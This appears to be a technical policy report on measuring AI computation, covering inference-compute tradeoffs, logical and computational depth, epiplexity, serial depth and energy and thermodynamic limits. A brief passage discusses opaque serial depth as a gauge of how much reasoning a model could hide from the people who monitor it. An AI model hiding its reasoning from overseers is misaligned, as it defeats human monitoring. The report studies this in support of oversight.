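Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* says that trading training compute against inference compute often works only over a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period studied, and that models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. This suggests that users cannot turn a weak model into a leading one by running it for longer. But Ruiloba Portilla's analysis excludes repeated attempts with a checker, the case in which the 2023 study predicted extra inference compute would help most.

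Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose a company can train a model with 10^25 FLOP that uses 10^15 FLOP per answer, or an equally good one with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^16 FLOP per answer. The first takes 9 × 10^24 more FLOP to train but 9 × 10^15 fewer for each answer, so it uses less compute in total after a billion answers. A company with millions of customers would choose the first, while someone who needs only a few answers would choose the second. Ord points out that this could make some misuse easier. A criminal who steals a model to get information about a weapon may need only a few good answers, and could use a lot of compute for each.

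A developer who expects users to make repeated attempts should also train a different kind of model. With 140 billion FLOP per token, a user can run a 70-billion-parameter model once or a 7-billion-parameter model ten times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas for this choice to 106 small models. For a given amount of training compute, the best model was much smaller than under the Chinchilla split and trained on far more text. They then trained some models this way and confirmed the advantage. However, the largest had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scoring assumed that someone could recognise a correct answer.

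### Could a law limit inference compute?

Inference compute is a poor basis for classifying models because it depends on how a model is used. A developer can calculate training compute before release, but users decide afterwards how long to run the model and how many copies to use. The same model may use 1,000 tokens to answer a simple question and a billion to work on a research problem.

Choosing a limit for individual uses would also be hard. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average, so a limit low enough to cover them would also cover ordinary work by a great many programmers. The hacking would be missed if the limit were high enough to cover only projects like the Navier–Stokes proof.

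Regulators could still monitor or restrict how people use models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of doing this, based on the products of four large providers and on published research.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology already in commercial use | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request, identifying customers, limiting usage, suspending access |
| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Using secure hardware to prove which model ran |
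| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Mathematical proofs that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Monitoring the energy used by each request |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, though a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven methods they checked. "In commercial use" means only that a provider already has the basic technology. For example, providers count tokens to bill customers, but a regulator would still need a way to check that providers were reporting those counts honestly.

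The methods work best against users with few resources. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against such users, but none against a state that runs models on its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without a provider to count tokens or cut off access. A customer of a commercial service can try to avoid its limits by spreading requests over many accounts.

Privacy is another obstacle. Checking a training run mainly affects the developer, but monitoring individual requests could reveal what ordinary people ask. Ansari compares the legal position of such monitoring to that of communications surveillance. Any fixed limit on inference would also become outdated as algorithms improve, just as a fixed training threshold does.

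Inference still matters for training thresholds, because it can make a model below the threshold perform like one above it. Ansari suggests that extra inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rates, this would take about 200 to 600 times as many tokens, if the exchange works over such a wide range. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should allow for gains from inference.

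A regulator could also specify how much inference compute developers must allow in safety tests. AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones. The budget should account for falling prices, since people may use a model long after its release. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a test of what someone could do with $10 next year should allow about $50 to $100 per attempt at today's prices.

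## Logical depth and related measures from the theory of computation

Counts of training and inference compute include every operation performed, whether or not the result needed it. In "Logical Depth and Physical Complexity" (1988), the physicist Charles Bennett instead wanted to determine, from an object alone, how much computation it must have taken to produce.

In a later chapter, *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett explains why more familiar measures of complexity fail. Free energy, a physical system's capacity for irreversible change, ranks a vat of nitroglycerine above a human body. Information content ranks a sequence of coin tosses above a book of the same length.

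### Kolmogorov complexity

Bennett's measure builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a string x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

U is a universal computer, which can simulate any other computer, and |p| is the length of the program p. Switching to a different universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of the instructions for simulating one machine on the other.

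A million zeros have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore highest for random strings, which are not the product of useful work.

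### Logical depth

Bennett wanted to measure the work it takes to expose an object's "buried redundancy", a phrase *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes from an early account of the idea. He first considered the running time of the shortest program that produces the object, but *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains that this depends too much on the choice of universal computer. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a century, while another program for it has 1,001 bits and runs for a second. The string would count as deep, but on a slightly different computer the fast program might be the shorter one, and the string would count as shallow.

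Bennett therefore allowed programs that are nearly as short as the shortest. The logical depth of x at significance level s is

depth_s(x) = min { t : some program p outputs x within t steps, and |p| < K(x) + s }

The significance level, s, works like a confidence level in statistics. If someone typed programs at random, a particular program s bits longer than another would turn up 2^s times less often. With s = 20, the definition excludes a fast program only if it is at least about a million times less likely than the shortest one. Any string is shallow if s is larger than its length, because a program can store the string and print it.

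Three strings of a million bits show how depth differs from complexity:

| String | Shortest known program | Running time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A short loop | About a million steps | Low |
| Coin tosses | The string itself, with an instruction to print it | About a million steps | Low |
| Result of a long computation | A short simulation | About 10^12 steps | Probably high |

The third string comes from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a computer updates repeatedly by a fixed rule. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) uses the successive values of the central cell as an example. These values look random, and computing N of them the obvious way takes about N² operations. The depth is only "probably" high because nobody has ruled out a short program that finds the values faster. Bennett says the same about the second million digits of pi.

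An old object can also have little logical depth. In Bennett's account, a fossil is deep because only a long evolution could plausibly have produced it, but an old rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its ageing.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a small probability if the process involves chance. He called this the slow growth law.

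The reason is easiest to see from another of his formulations, which defines depth as the time a computer needs to produce an object from a random program, meaning one that is nearly impossible to compress. Suppose x is shallow, so that such a program produces it quickly, and a fast process that takes 1,000 bits to describe turns x into y. Joining the program for x to the description of the process gives a fast program for y. Shortening this joined program by much more than 1,000 bits would give a way to shorten the original program for x, so the joined program is also hard to compress, and y is therefore shallow too.

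The law allows copying. One bacterium can quickly fill a bottle of nutrient with descendants, but the full bottle is hardly deeper than the bacterium. Joining two shallow objects can also produce a deep one if they are related in the right way. For example, if someone encrypts a deep file by combining it bit by bit with an equally long random key, the encrypted file and the key each look like coin tosses and are therefore shallow. Together they are deep, because anyone can quickly recover the original file from them.

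### Why nobody can compute depth

Finding the depth of a string x requires knowing K(x). Running all the shorter programs is not enough to determine K(x), because some of them run forever and no general method can identify which. A program that has run for a long time might still halt and output x.

The length of any known program that outputs x is an upper limit on K(x), the length of the shortest such program. If the known program is within s bits of the shortest, its running time is also an upper limit on the depth of x at significance s. If it is longer, the programs within s bits of the shortest might all be slower, and x might be deeper than this running time suggests.

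Researchers sometimes use a rough substitute for logical depth. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) approximates an image's depth by the time it takes to decompress a compressed version of it. The result depends on the compression software, which may miss patterns that a better program would find.

### Levin's complexity and computational depth

Leonid Levin combined length and running time into one number:

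Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : p outputs x within t steps }

Including log₂ t in a program's score, where t is its running time, solves the problem of programs that never stop. A program that stores the string and prints it gives an initial score, and any program that runs for so long that log₂ t exceeds this can't have the lowest score. The search always ends, though it would take far too long for any string of practical interest.

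But the logarithm makes Levin's measure almost useless for comparing training runs. The 3.8 × 10^25 operations in Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining add only 85 bits to the score, and doubling them would add one more. By comparison, the model's weights (its trained parameters) take up about 6.5 trillion bits.

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, remove the significance level instead. They define K^t(x) as the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a time limit t, which depends on the length of x. The basic computational depth is

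bcd^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x)

This is the number of extra bits a program needs if it has to be fast. Both terms are small for the million zeros, and both are about a million bits for the coin tosses. For the cellular automaton, K(x) is small, but a program limited to far fewer than 10^12 steps might have to store most of the string, which would make the depth close to a million bits.

Antunes and colleagues also proved that many strings are deep. Among strings of 1,000 bits, at least 2^100 have a computational depth of about 900 bits or more, even if the time limit is 2^1000 steps. The definition is simpler than Bennett's, but computational depth is also uncomputable because it includes K(x). *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that, for depth with a polynomial time limit, the slow growth law depends on unproven assumptions about which problems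 are hard.

### How deep is a trained model?

A training run is a program that outputs a model's weights, so its operation count may be an upper limit on the weights' logical depth, depending on the program's length. This is an inference from the definitions, not an established result.

If the program has to contain the training text, it is too long. Even compressed to 2 bits per token, Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take up about 31 trillion bits, almost five times as much as the weights. A program that stored the weights instead would be much shorter and finish almost immediately.

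One solution is to supply the text separately. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) gives the conditional version of Bennett's definition, in which a program can read a second string, here the training text, that doesn't count towards its length. The program then needs only the training code and a seed for generating random numbers. If these take up 10 million bits, the program is at most 10 million bits longer than the shortest one, because no program can have fewer than zero bits. The training run therefore sets an upper limit on depth at a significance level slightly above 10 million. Another program could use the extra length this level allows to store some of the weights, but less than 0.001% of them.

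The limit also requires the run to be exactly repeatable. If thousands of chips add numbers in a slightly different order on a second run, the rounding differs and so do the final weights. Someone must also choose the computer on which the steps are counted. Bennett's depth is independent of the machine only up to a polynomial, so 10^25 steps on one universal computer could be 10^50 on another. That precision is enough for proving theorems, but not for distinguishing a 10^25 FLOP model from a 10^26 FLOP one.

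A more efficient training method produces different weights, so it doesn't directly lower the upper limit on the work needed to produce the old ones. It does lower the limit for producing a model that is equally good. If one company reaches a certain loss with 10^25 FLOP and another reaches it with 10^24 FLOP on the same data, at most 10^24 FLOP is needed to reach that loss. A developer's effective compute rises when the developer improves on an old method, whereas depth compares every method with the best possible one, which nobody knows.

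Supplying the data separately can also hide a lot of computation. If the data include answers from a large teacher model, the student's depth excludes the computation used to train the teacher. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2009) describes depth as a lower bound on computation time only "in absence of auxiliary information". Stolen weights are an example of such information, since a rival who has them needs no training.

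### Shorter programs for model weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a self-contained program that is much shorter than the weights it produces. The program replays a training process in which, at each step, a student model generates many possible batches of training text from a known random seed. A teacher model picks one batch for the student to train on, and the program records only that choice. When the two models make similar predictions, recording the choice takes very few bits.

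For language models with a near-optimal split between parameters and text, this takes about 1 bit per parameter. The best methods for rounding the weights directly need up to about 4 bits per parameter to keep the loss in quality small. But to recover the student from the shorter code, a computer has to repeat its training. The shortest known description is therefore slower to decode than the longer ones, as one would expect of a deep object. This doesn't prove that the student is deep, because someone may yet find a format that is both short and fast.

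*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimated the complexity of networks' weights. The estimate fell as networks learned and rose when they overfitted, or fit quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new data. But a short program usually generates a network's initial weights from a seed, so their true Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, and they look complex only to an observer who can't find the seed.

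### Deep but useless

Even a perfect measure of depth would not measure capability. A computer could scramble a number 10^25 times, recording one bit at regular intervals until it had a trillion bits. The resulting file would be useless, but if there is no faster way to produce it, it would be as much the product of a long computation as a leading model's weights are.

Bennett did not intend depth to measure usefulness. He rejected definitions of complexity based on what an object can do, because a dead body, a book or a fossil seems complex even though it does nothing. A useful object can also be shallow. For example, a short, fast list-sorting program takes hardly any time to print.

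If logically deep models tend to be capable, this is because developers direct the computation towards predicting text or solving problems. Logical depth therefore adds little to a forecast that already uses loss or test results. It is more useful for explaining why an operation count can be misleading. The count includes wasted work, and even necessary work may produce nothing that helps with other tasks.

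### Epiplexity: structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much useful structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Among all programs P that can generate the data X and calculate its probability within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to store the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, and the second is its "time-bounded entropy", the part that still looks random.

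The time limit changes how the measure treats pseudorandom numbers. A good generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin tosses. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low, even with a time limit, because the generator is short and fast. But a learner who doesn't have the seed can't predict them. Finzi and colleagues proved that, if the generator is secure, the output has almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

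In practice, the programs are neural networks, and the time limit is a number of FLOP that covers training the network and running it on the data. The simpler of two estimates adds up the gap between the loss at each training step and the final loss. This is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Random data gives a flat curve with no area, and very simple data gives a curve that drops at once and then stays flat, so the area is small. The area is large only when the loss falls steadily over a long period of training.

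If the loss after D tokens is E + (D₀/D)^β, as in the scaling laws for a large enough model, the area is

β / (1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

With β = 0.3, ten times as much text would give about five times the epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic, because subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give an upper limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) later gave it a stronger theoretical basis by proving that the area is related to the length of a code for the network's parameters. The more rigorous estimate, which uses requential coding, is typically 2 to 10 times slower and gives values several times smaller, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

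Experiments by Finzi and colleagues show that the same amount of computation can have very different outcomes. The researchers ran three cellular automata, with programs almost identical apart from the rule, for 48 steps on 64 cells. They then trained language models to predict the result from the starting row.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats a simple pattern | Low | Low |
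| 30 | Looks random | High | Low |
| 54 | Mixes order and disorder | Medium | High |

In another experiment, they trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the position first, so the model had to work out how the game might have reached it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, models from the two groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead.

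Text also had higher epiplexity than images, with the same 6 × 10^18 FLOP for each. More than 99% of the information in the image data was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why pretraining on text improves so many other abilities. An extrapolation from published scaling laws to 10^25 FLOP and a trillion tokens also gave text the highest epiplexity.

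These results suggest that epiplexity could help developers choose training data, but it is a weaker measure of how capable a model is. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task, and more computation can reduce epiplexity. When they gave a model enough compute to simulate rule 54 step by step, it no longer needed complicated shortcuts, and epiplexity suddenly fell. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that developers can't easily train a model to increase epiplexity directly, because neither estimate gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute to calculate.

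### Steps that have to happen in order

Epiplexity still treats the time limit as a total number of operations. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the order of the operations also matters. In an easy Sudoku, a player can fill in many squares independently, so several players could share the work. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so extra players don't help. Many easy puzzles may take as many operations as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

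Liu and colleagues define parallel and serial problems using circuits of simple logic gates. A problem is parallel if, for inputs of size N, a circuit can solve it with a number of gates that grows as a power of N and a longest chain of gates that grows only as a power of log N. For an input of a million bits, log₂ N is about 20, so the chain might be 20 or 400 gates long instead of a million. Other problems are "inherently serial". Most computer scientists believe that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

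The hypothesis is that reasoning, planning and simulating physical systems are inherently serial, so progress on them requires longer chains of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the length of the chain for one token. Writing out its reasoning lengthens the chain, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning can involve about 1.3 million layer computations in sequence.

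Liu and colleagues cite several experiments that fit the hypothesis, though they ran no new ones. In one, networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network uses roughly 100 times as many operations per decision. In another, models solved mathematics problems from four benchmarks with a fixed total number of tokens. One long chain of reasoning worked better than a majority vote over many short ones.

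Counting sequential steps can also be misleading. A diffusion model starts with noise and refines it over many steps, one after another. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model whose network has a fixed number of layers can't solve inherently serial problems, even with infinitely many steps. This may be why one diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

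The theory covers the hardest cases of a problem, but typical cases may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Many useful tasks may also need only short chains of steps. *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (2018) calculates that an algorithm whose running time grows with the logarithm of the input's length would take about 30 steps on an input of a billion bits, which a network with 30 layers could handle.

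OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also shows how much a group can do in parallel. At the agents' average pace, one agent working alone would have taken about 100 years to write what 10,000 wrote in 88 hours. The agents exchanged ideas, so the work was not fully parallel, but the longest chain of reasoning was probably far shorter than the total token count.

Developers can estimate serial depth from a model's design, unlike Bennett's depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an algorithm for an upper limit on "opaque" serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing its reasoning in readable form. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that an evaluator can work out before training, from the model's architecture and the plans for training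 and using it. Reinforcement learning and distillation do not normally change its value.

Both measures are meant to show how much reasoning a model could hide from people who monitor it. Sheffield and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, their version mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Models became much more capable over the same period, partly by writing longer chains of reasoning, which opaque serial depth does not count.

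## Energy, entropy and power as measures of computation

"Energy" can refer to several quantities when it is used to measure computation. A physicist might calculate the least energy that a computation requires, or the entropy in the history of an object, while a regulator would be more likely to measure the electricity a data centre uses. Energy may look like a more solid basis for comparing computations than logical depth, because people can measure the electricity a real computer uses and the heat it gives off, whereas logical depth counts the steps of an imaginary computer.

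### The least heat needed to erase a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. His argument relies on entropy, which measures uncertainty about the state of a system. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Resetting the bit to 0, whatever its value, leaves only one possible state and reduces the entropy to zero.

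By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Physicists call it the Landauer limit.

The minimum heat needed to erase a bit is lower if the bit is predictable. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has 47% of the entropy of a fair one, so erasing it requires 47% of the heat. Ordinary logic gates also lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. When the inputs are random, the gate takes in two bits of information and outputs 0.81, and losing the other 1.19 bits must produce heat.

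The principle went untested for about fifty years, partly because physicists had no way to calculate from a particle's path how much heat it releases (*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, 2014). A French team reported a test in 2012 and gave a fuller account in *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015). Their one-bit memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points created two traps, and the bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right.

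To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser until the bead could cross between the traps, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and then turned the laser back up. They did this a few hundred times at each setting. The average heat fitted the formula

Q = kT × (ln 2 + 8.15 / τ)

where τ is the number of seconds for which the water pushed the bead. The formula gives about 3.4 times the Landauer limit for a five-second push and 1.4 times for a thirty-second one. When the researchers let the fit choose the constant instead of assuming ln 2 (0.693), they got 0.72.

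Some individual erasures released less heat than the limit because water molecules randomly knocked the bead the right way. This doesn't break the second law, which concerns averages. The researchers counted only runs in which the bead ended up in the correct trap. They also left out the heat from adjusting the laser, which simulations suggested was about a tenth of the limit. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a result consistent with the limit in tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory device than a bead in water.

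### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid most of this heat if it avoids erasing things. In 1973, Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to make any computation reversible, so that each state of the machine has only one possible predecessor:

1. The machine computes the answer, recording every step so that it loses no information.
2. It copies the answer into blank storage, which erases nothing.
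3. It runs the first stage backwards, which turns the record of steps back into blank storage.

At the end, the machine holds only the original input and the answer. The process takes about twice as many steps as the ordinary computation and needs a lot of temporary storage. Bennett also showed that splitting the computation into segments reduces the storage. For a computation of 10^12 steps with a working memory of 10^6 squares of tape, the storage falls from about 10^12 squares to 2 × 10^9, and the time doubles again.

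A reversible machine needs only a small driving force to keep it moving forwards. In Bennett's chemical model of a computer, a step that uses a small energy ε runs at ε/kT times the maximum speed. At 1% of full speed, each step uses 1% of kT, well below the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, and at lower speeds it uses even less. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a supporting experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing information, and the energy lost could be far below the limit.

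A useful operation therefore has no fixed minimum energy. Reusing the machine eventually requires clearing the old inputs and answers, but the energy this takes depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the number of operations performed. At the Landauer limit, clearing all 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1's training text from memory would take less than a millionth of a joule, even at 20 bits per token.

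No AI developer can take advantage of this yet. Engineers have built some reversible devices, but Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) say in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that these devices are not ready for widespread use.

### The cost of speed and precision

Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers. A machine can reach it only if engineers are free to use any physical process, however slow. Stochastic thermodynamics, a branch of physics developed over the past few decades, deals with small systems that change quickly. Its central quantity is the entropy production

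σ = ΔS + Q / kT

where ΔS is the change in the computer's own entropy (in units of k) and Q is the heat it releases. At the Landauer limit, σ is zero. When σ is positive, the computer has wasted energy that nobody can recover.

Finishing in a limited time makes some waste unavoidable. If p₀ and p_τ are the probabilities of each state at the start and end, then

σ ≥ (Σ |p₀ − p_τ|)² / 2A

where A is the average number of times the system jumps between states along the way. Resetting a random bit to 0 changes each of the two probabilities by a half, so the minimum waste is 1/(2A). With ten jumps it is 0.05 kT, and with one jump it is 0.5 kT, not much less than the Landauer limit itself. A faster process generally leaves time for fewer jumps, so the minimum goes up. The bead experiment had a similar pattern, with the extra heat doubling when the time halved.

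Precision also requires energy. For a device in a steady state, σ is at least twice the square of the ratio of a current's average to its standard deviation. To keep random fluctuations in the current within about 1% of the average, the device must dissipate at least 20,000 kT.

Chips also waste energy because their clock makes them repeat the same physical process at every tick, and such a process can be perfectly efficient for only one pattern of inputs. For example, an eraser designed for random bits releases kT ln 2 of heat even if the bit it receives is always 0 and so contains no information. Computers waste more energy because their parts work separately. If two bits are always equal, erasing them together only requires releasing the heat for one bit, but two erasers that can't communicate release the heat for two.

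Condon and colleagues use this last effect to show that circuits with similar numbers of gates can have very different minimum waste. They compared two circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. One works like a knockout tournament, combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one result remains. The other is a chain that checks the bits one at a time. The tournament's minimum waste grows in proportion to n, while the chain's stays below a constant however large n gets. In the chain, the running answer is almost certainly 0 after a few bits, so erasing it later adds almost no waste. The tournament produces many uncertain intermediate results, all of which it has to erase. But it finishes much sooner, since its number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n.

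These proofs assume that engineers could build each gate as efficient as the second law allows, but real gates are far less efficient. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, explains that electronic computers use far more than kT to keep their memory stable, synchronise signals and switch quickly. Ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, come within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit, according to Wolpert and colleagues.

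### Thermodynamic depth

Lloyd and Pagels (1988), in *Complexity as Thermodynamic Depth*, used entropy to measure how hard an object was to put together. Like Bennett with logical depth, they wanted a measure that is low for both simple patterns and random noise, but they also wanted scientists to be able to calculate it. Landauer, a demanding critic, called their proposal "not conspicuously vacuous", as quoted in the online notes *Complexity Measures*.

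The thermodynamic depth of an object is the amount of information needed to identify which history produced it, given the object itself. If the possible histories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the depth is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An object with one possible history has a depth of zero, and one with eight equally likely histories has a depth of 3 bits.

A history is a sequence of states, and Lloyd and Pagels gave no rule for choosing the states. Crutchfield and Shalizi argue in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* that this makes the measure arbitrary. An observer who treats everything as a single state sees only one possible history and gets a depth of zero. An observer who divides each state into n equally likely versions adds log₂ n bits per step, and can make the depth as large as desired by increasing n.

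For example, a training run might take a million steps and end with a model of a certain loss. An observer who records only the step number sees one possible history, so the depth is zero. A second observer also records which of 1,024 text files the computer picked at random for each step. If the final loss reveals nothing about the order of the files, the depth for this observer is 10 bits per step, or 10 million bits in total. The number of operations is the same for both observers.

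Crutchfield and Shalizi also proved that depth grows at the rate at which the process generates randomness. In one of their examples, a system jumps at random among three states. Its depth increases by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at every step without limit, even though the sequence is pure noise, which Lloyd and Pagels wanted to be shallow. *Measuring complexity* (2019) also concludes that the measure describes disorder rather than history, as was intended.

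Crutchfield and Shalizi address this by using the smallest set of states that predicts the future as well as possible. In the three-state example, the past doesn't help predict the future, so one state is enough and the depth is zero. This makes the choice of states less arbitrary, but someone would still have to find them for a system as complicated as a data centre.

It is also unclear where a history should begin. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* points out that a stone could be a petrified plant, but a plant can't have once been a stone. The stone has more possible histories, so it might count as deeper than the plant. For a trained model, the history might start with the first training step, the writing of the training text or the evolution of the people who wrote it. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) still describes the measure as difficult to use in practice.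 The measure offers no reliable way to compare two training runs.

### Converting operations to gigawatt-hours

Metered electricity doesn't have this problem. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt machine uses in an hour.

Suppose a developer performs 10^26 FLOP, the level in several American laws and proposals, on chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP/s and draw 700 watts. If the developer gets 40% of the maximum speed:

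- Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
- The run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- At 700 watts, this uses 1.75 × 10^14 joules, or about 49 gigawatt-hours.

To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips drawing a total of 20 megawatts, excluding cooling, networking and the rest of each server.

Each operation uses about 1.75 × 10^-12 joules, roughly 600 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. But a single FLOP erases many bits, because the circuit that multiplies two numbers contains many simple gates, most of which lose information. The table assumes either one or 1,000 erased bits per FLOP.

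| | Energy for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Chips in the example | 49 gigawatt-hours |
| Landauer limit with 1,000 erased bits per FLOP | 80 kilowatt-hours |
| Landauer limit with one erased bit per FLOP | 80 watt-hours |

Even with 1,000 bits per FLOP, the minimum energy is roughly what a large electric car's battery holds, and the chips use about 600,000 times as much. The gap is so wide that the electricity a run uses depends almost entirely on engineering.

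The energy efficiency of chips also keeps changing. The chip in the example is close to Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The most efficient chip in that analysis, Meta's MTIA, reached 2.1 × 10^12.

| Chip | Peak FLOP/s per watt | Energy for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
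|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | About 49 gigawatt-hours |
| Meta MTIA | 2.1 × 10^12 | 33 gigawatt-hours |
| A leading chip in late 2026, if the trend continued | 4.1 × 10^12 | 17 gigawatt-hours |

The last row is a projection from the MTIA figure. If the projection is right, a developer with a current chip could perform 10^26 FLOP with about a third of the electricity an H100 needs. Using fewer digits per number also saves energy, so two runs with the same FLOP total can use quite different amounts of electricity.

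Efficiency has not improved fast enough to keep energy use down. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year. If the energy efficiency of chips improves by 40% a year, energy per run would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models was only doubling each year as of 2025. The figures cover different periods, and longer runs or lower precision would also make power grow more slowly than this calculation implies.

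### Capability per watt

Some researchers divide a model's performance by its power use. *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from 2025, combines Landauer's limit with a general definition of intelligence to derive bounds on how much intelligence a given amount of power can support. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) use as their main measure the share of questions a model answers correctly, divided by the chip's average power in watts.

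The study tested more than 20 models small enough to run locally, with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million questions and requests. An answer to a chat request counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. The table compares the best local model and chip from each year.

| Year | Model and chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt |
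|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.0008 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and lower power use a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule, which divides accuracy by the total energy used for each answer, rose 18-fold because the newer chips also finished sooner.

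The choice between watts and joules can reverse a ranking. Suppose two chips run the same model, one drawing 100 watts for one second per answer and the other 50 watts for ten seconds. The slower chip has twice the accuracy per watt, but it uses 500 joules per answer instead of 100.

The result also depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. A cloud chip that handled 64 requests together achieved 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule of one that handled them one at a time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured only the power of the AI chip or graphics processor, so the figures exclude cooling and the rest of the computer. They also note that software readings of power can be off by 10% to 15%.

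These ratios are useful to someone choosing a model for a laptop, but they don't measure a model's capability. A model that answers half the questions at 50 watts scores higher than one that answers 90% at 150 watts. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would care more about the second model and want to know which questions it could answer.

### What an electricity meter can reveal

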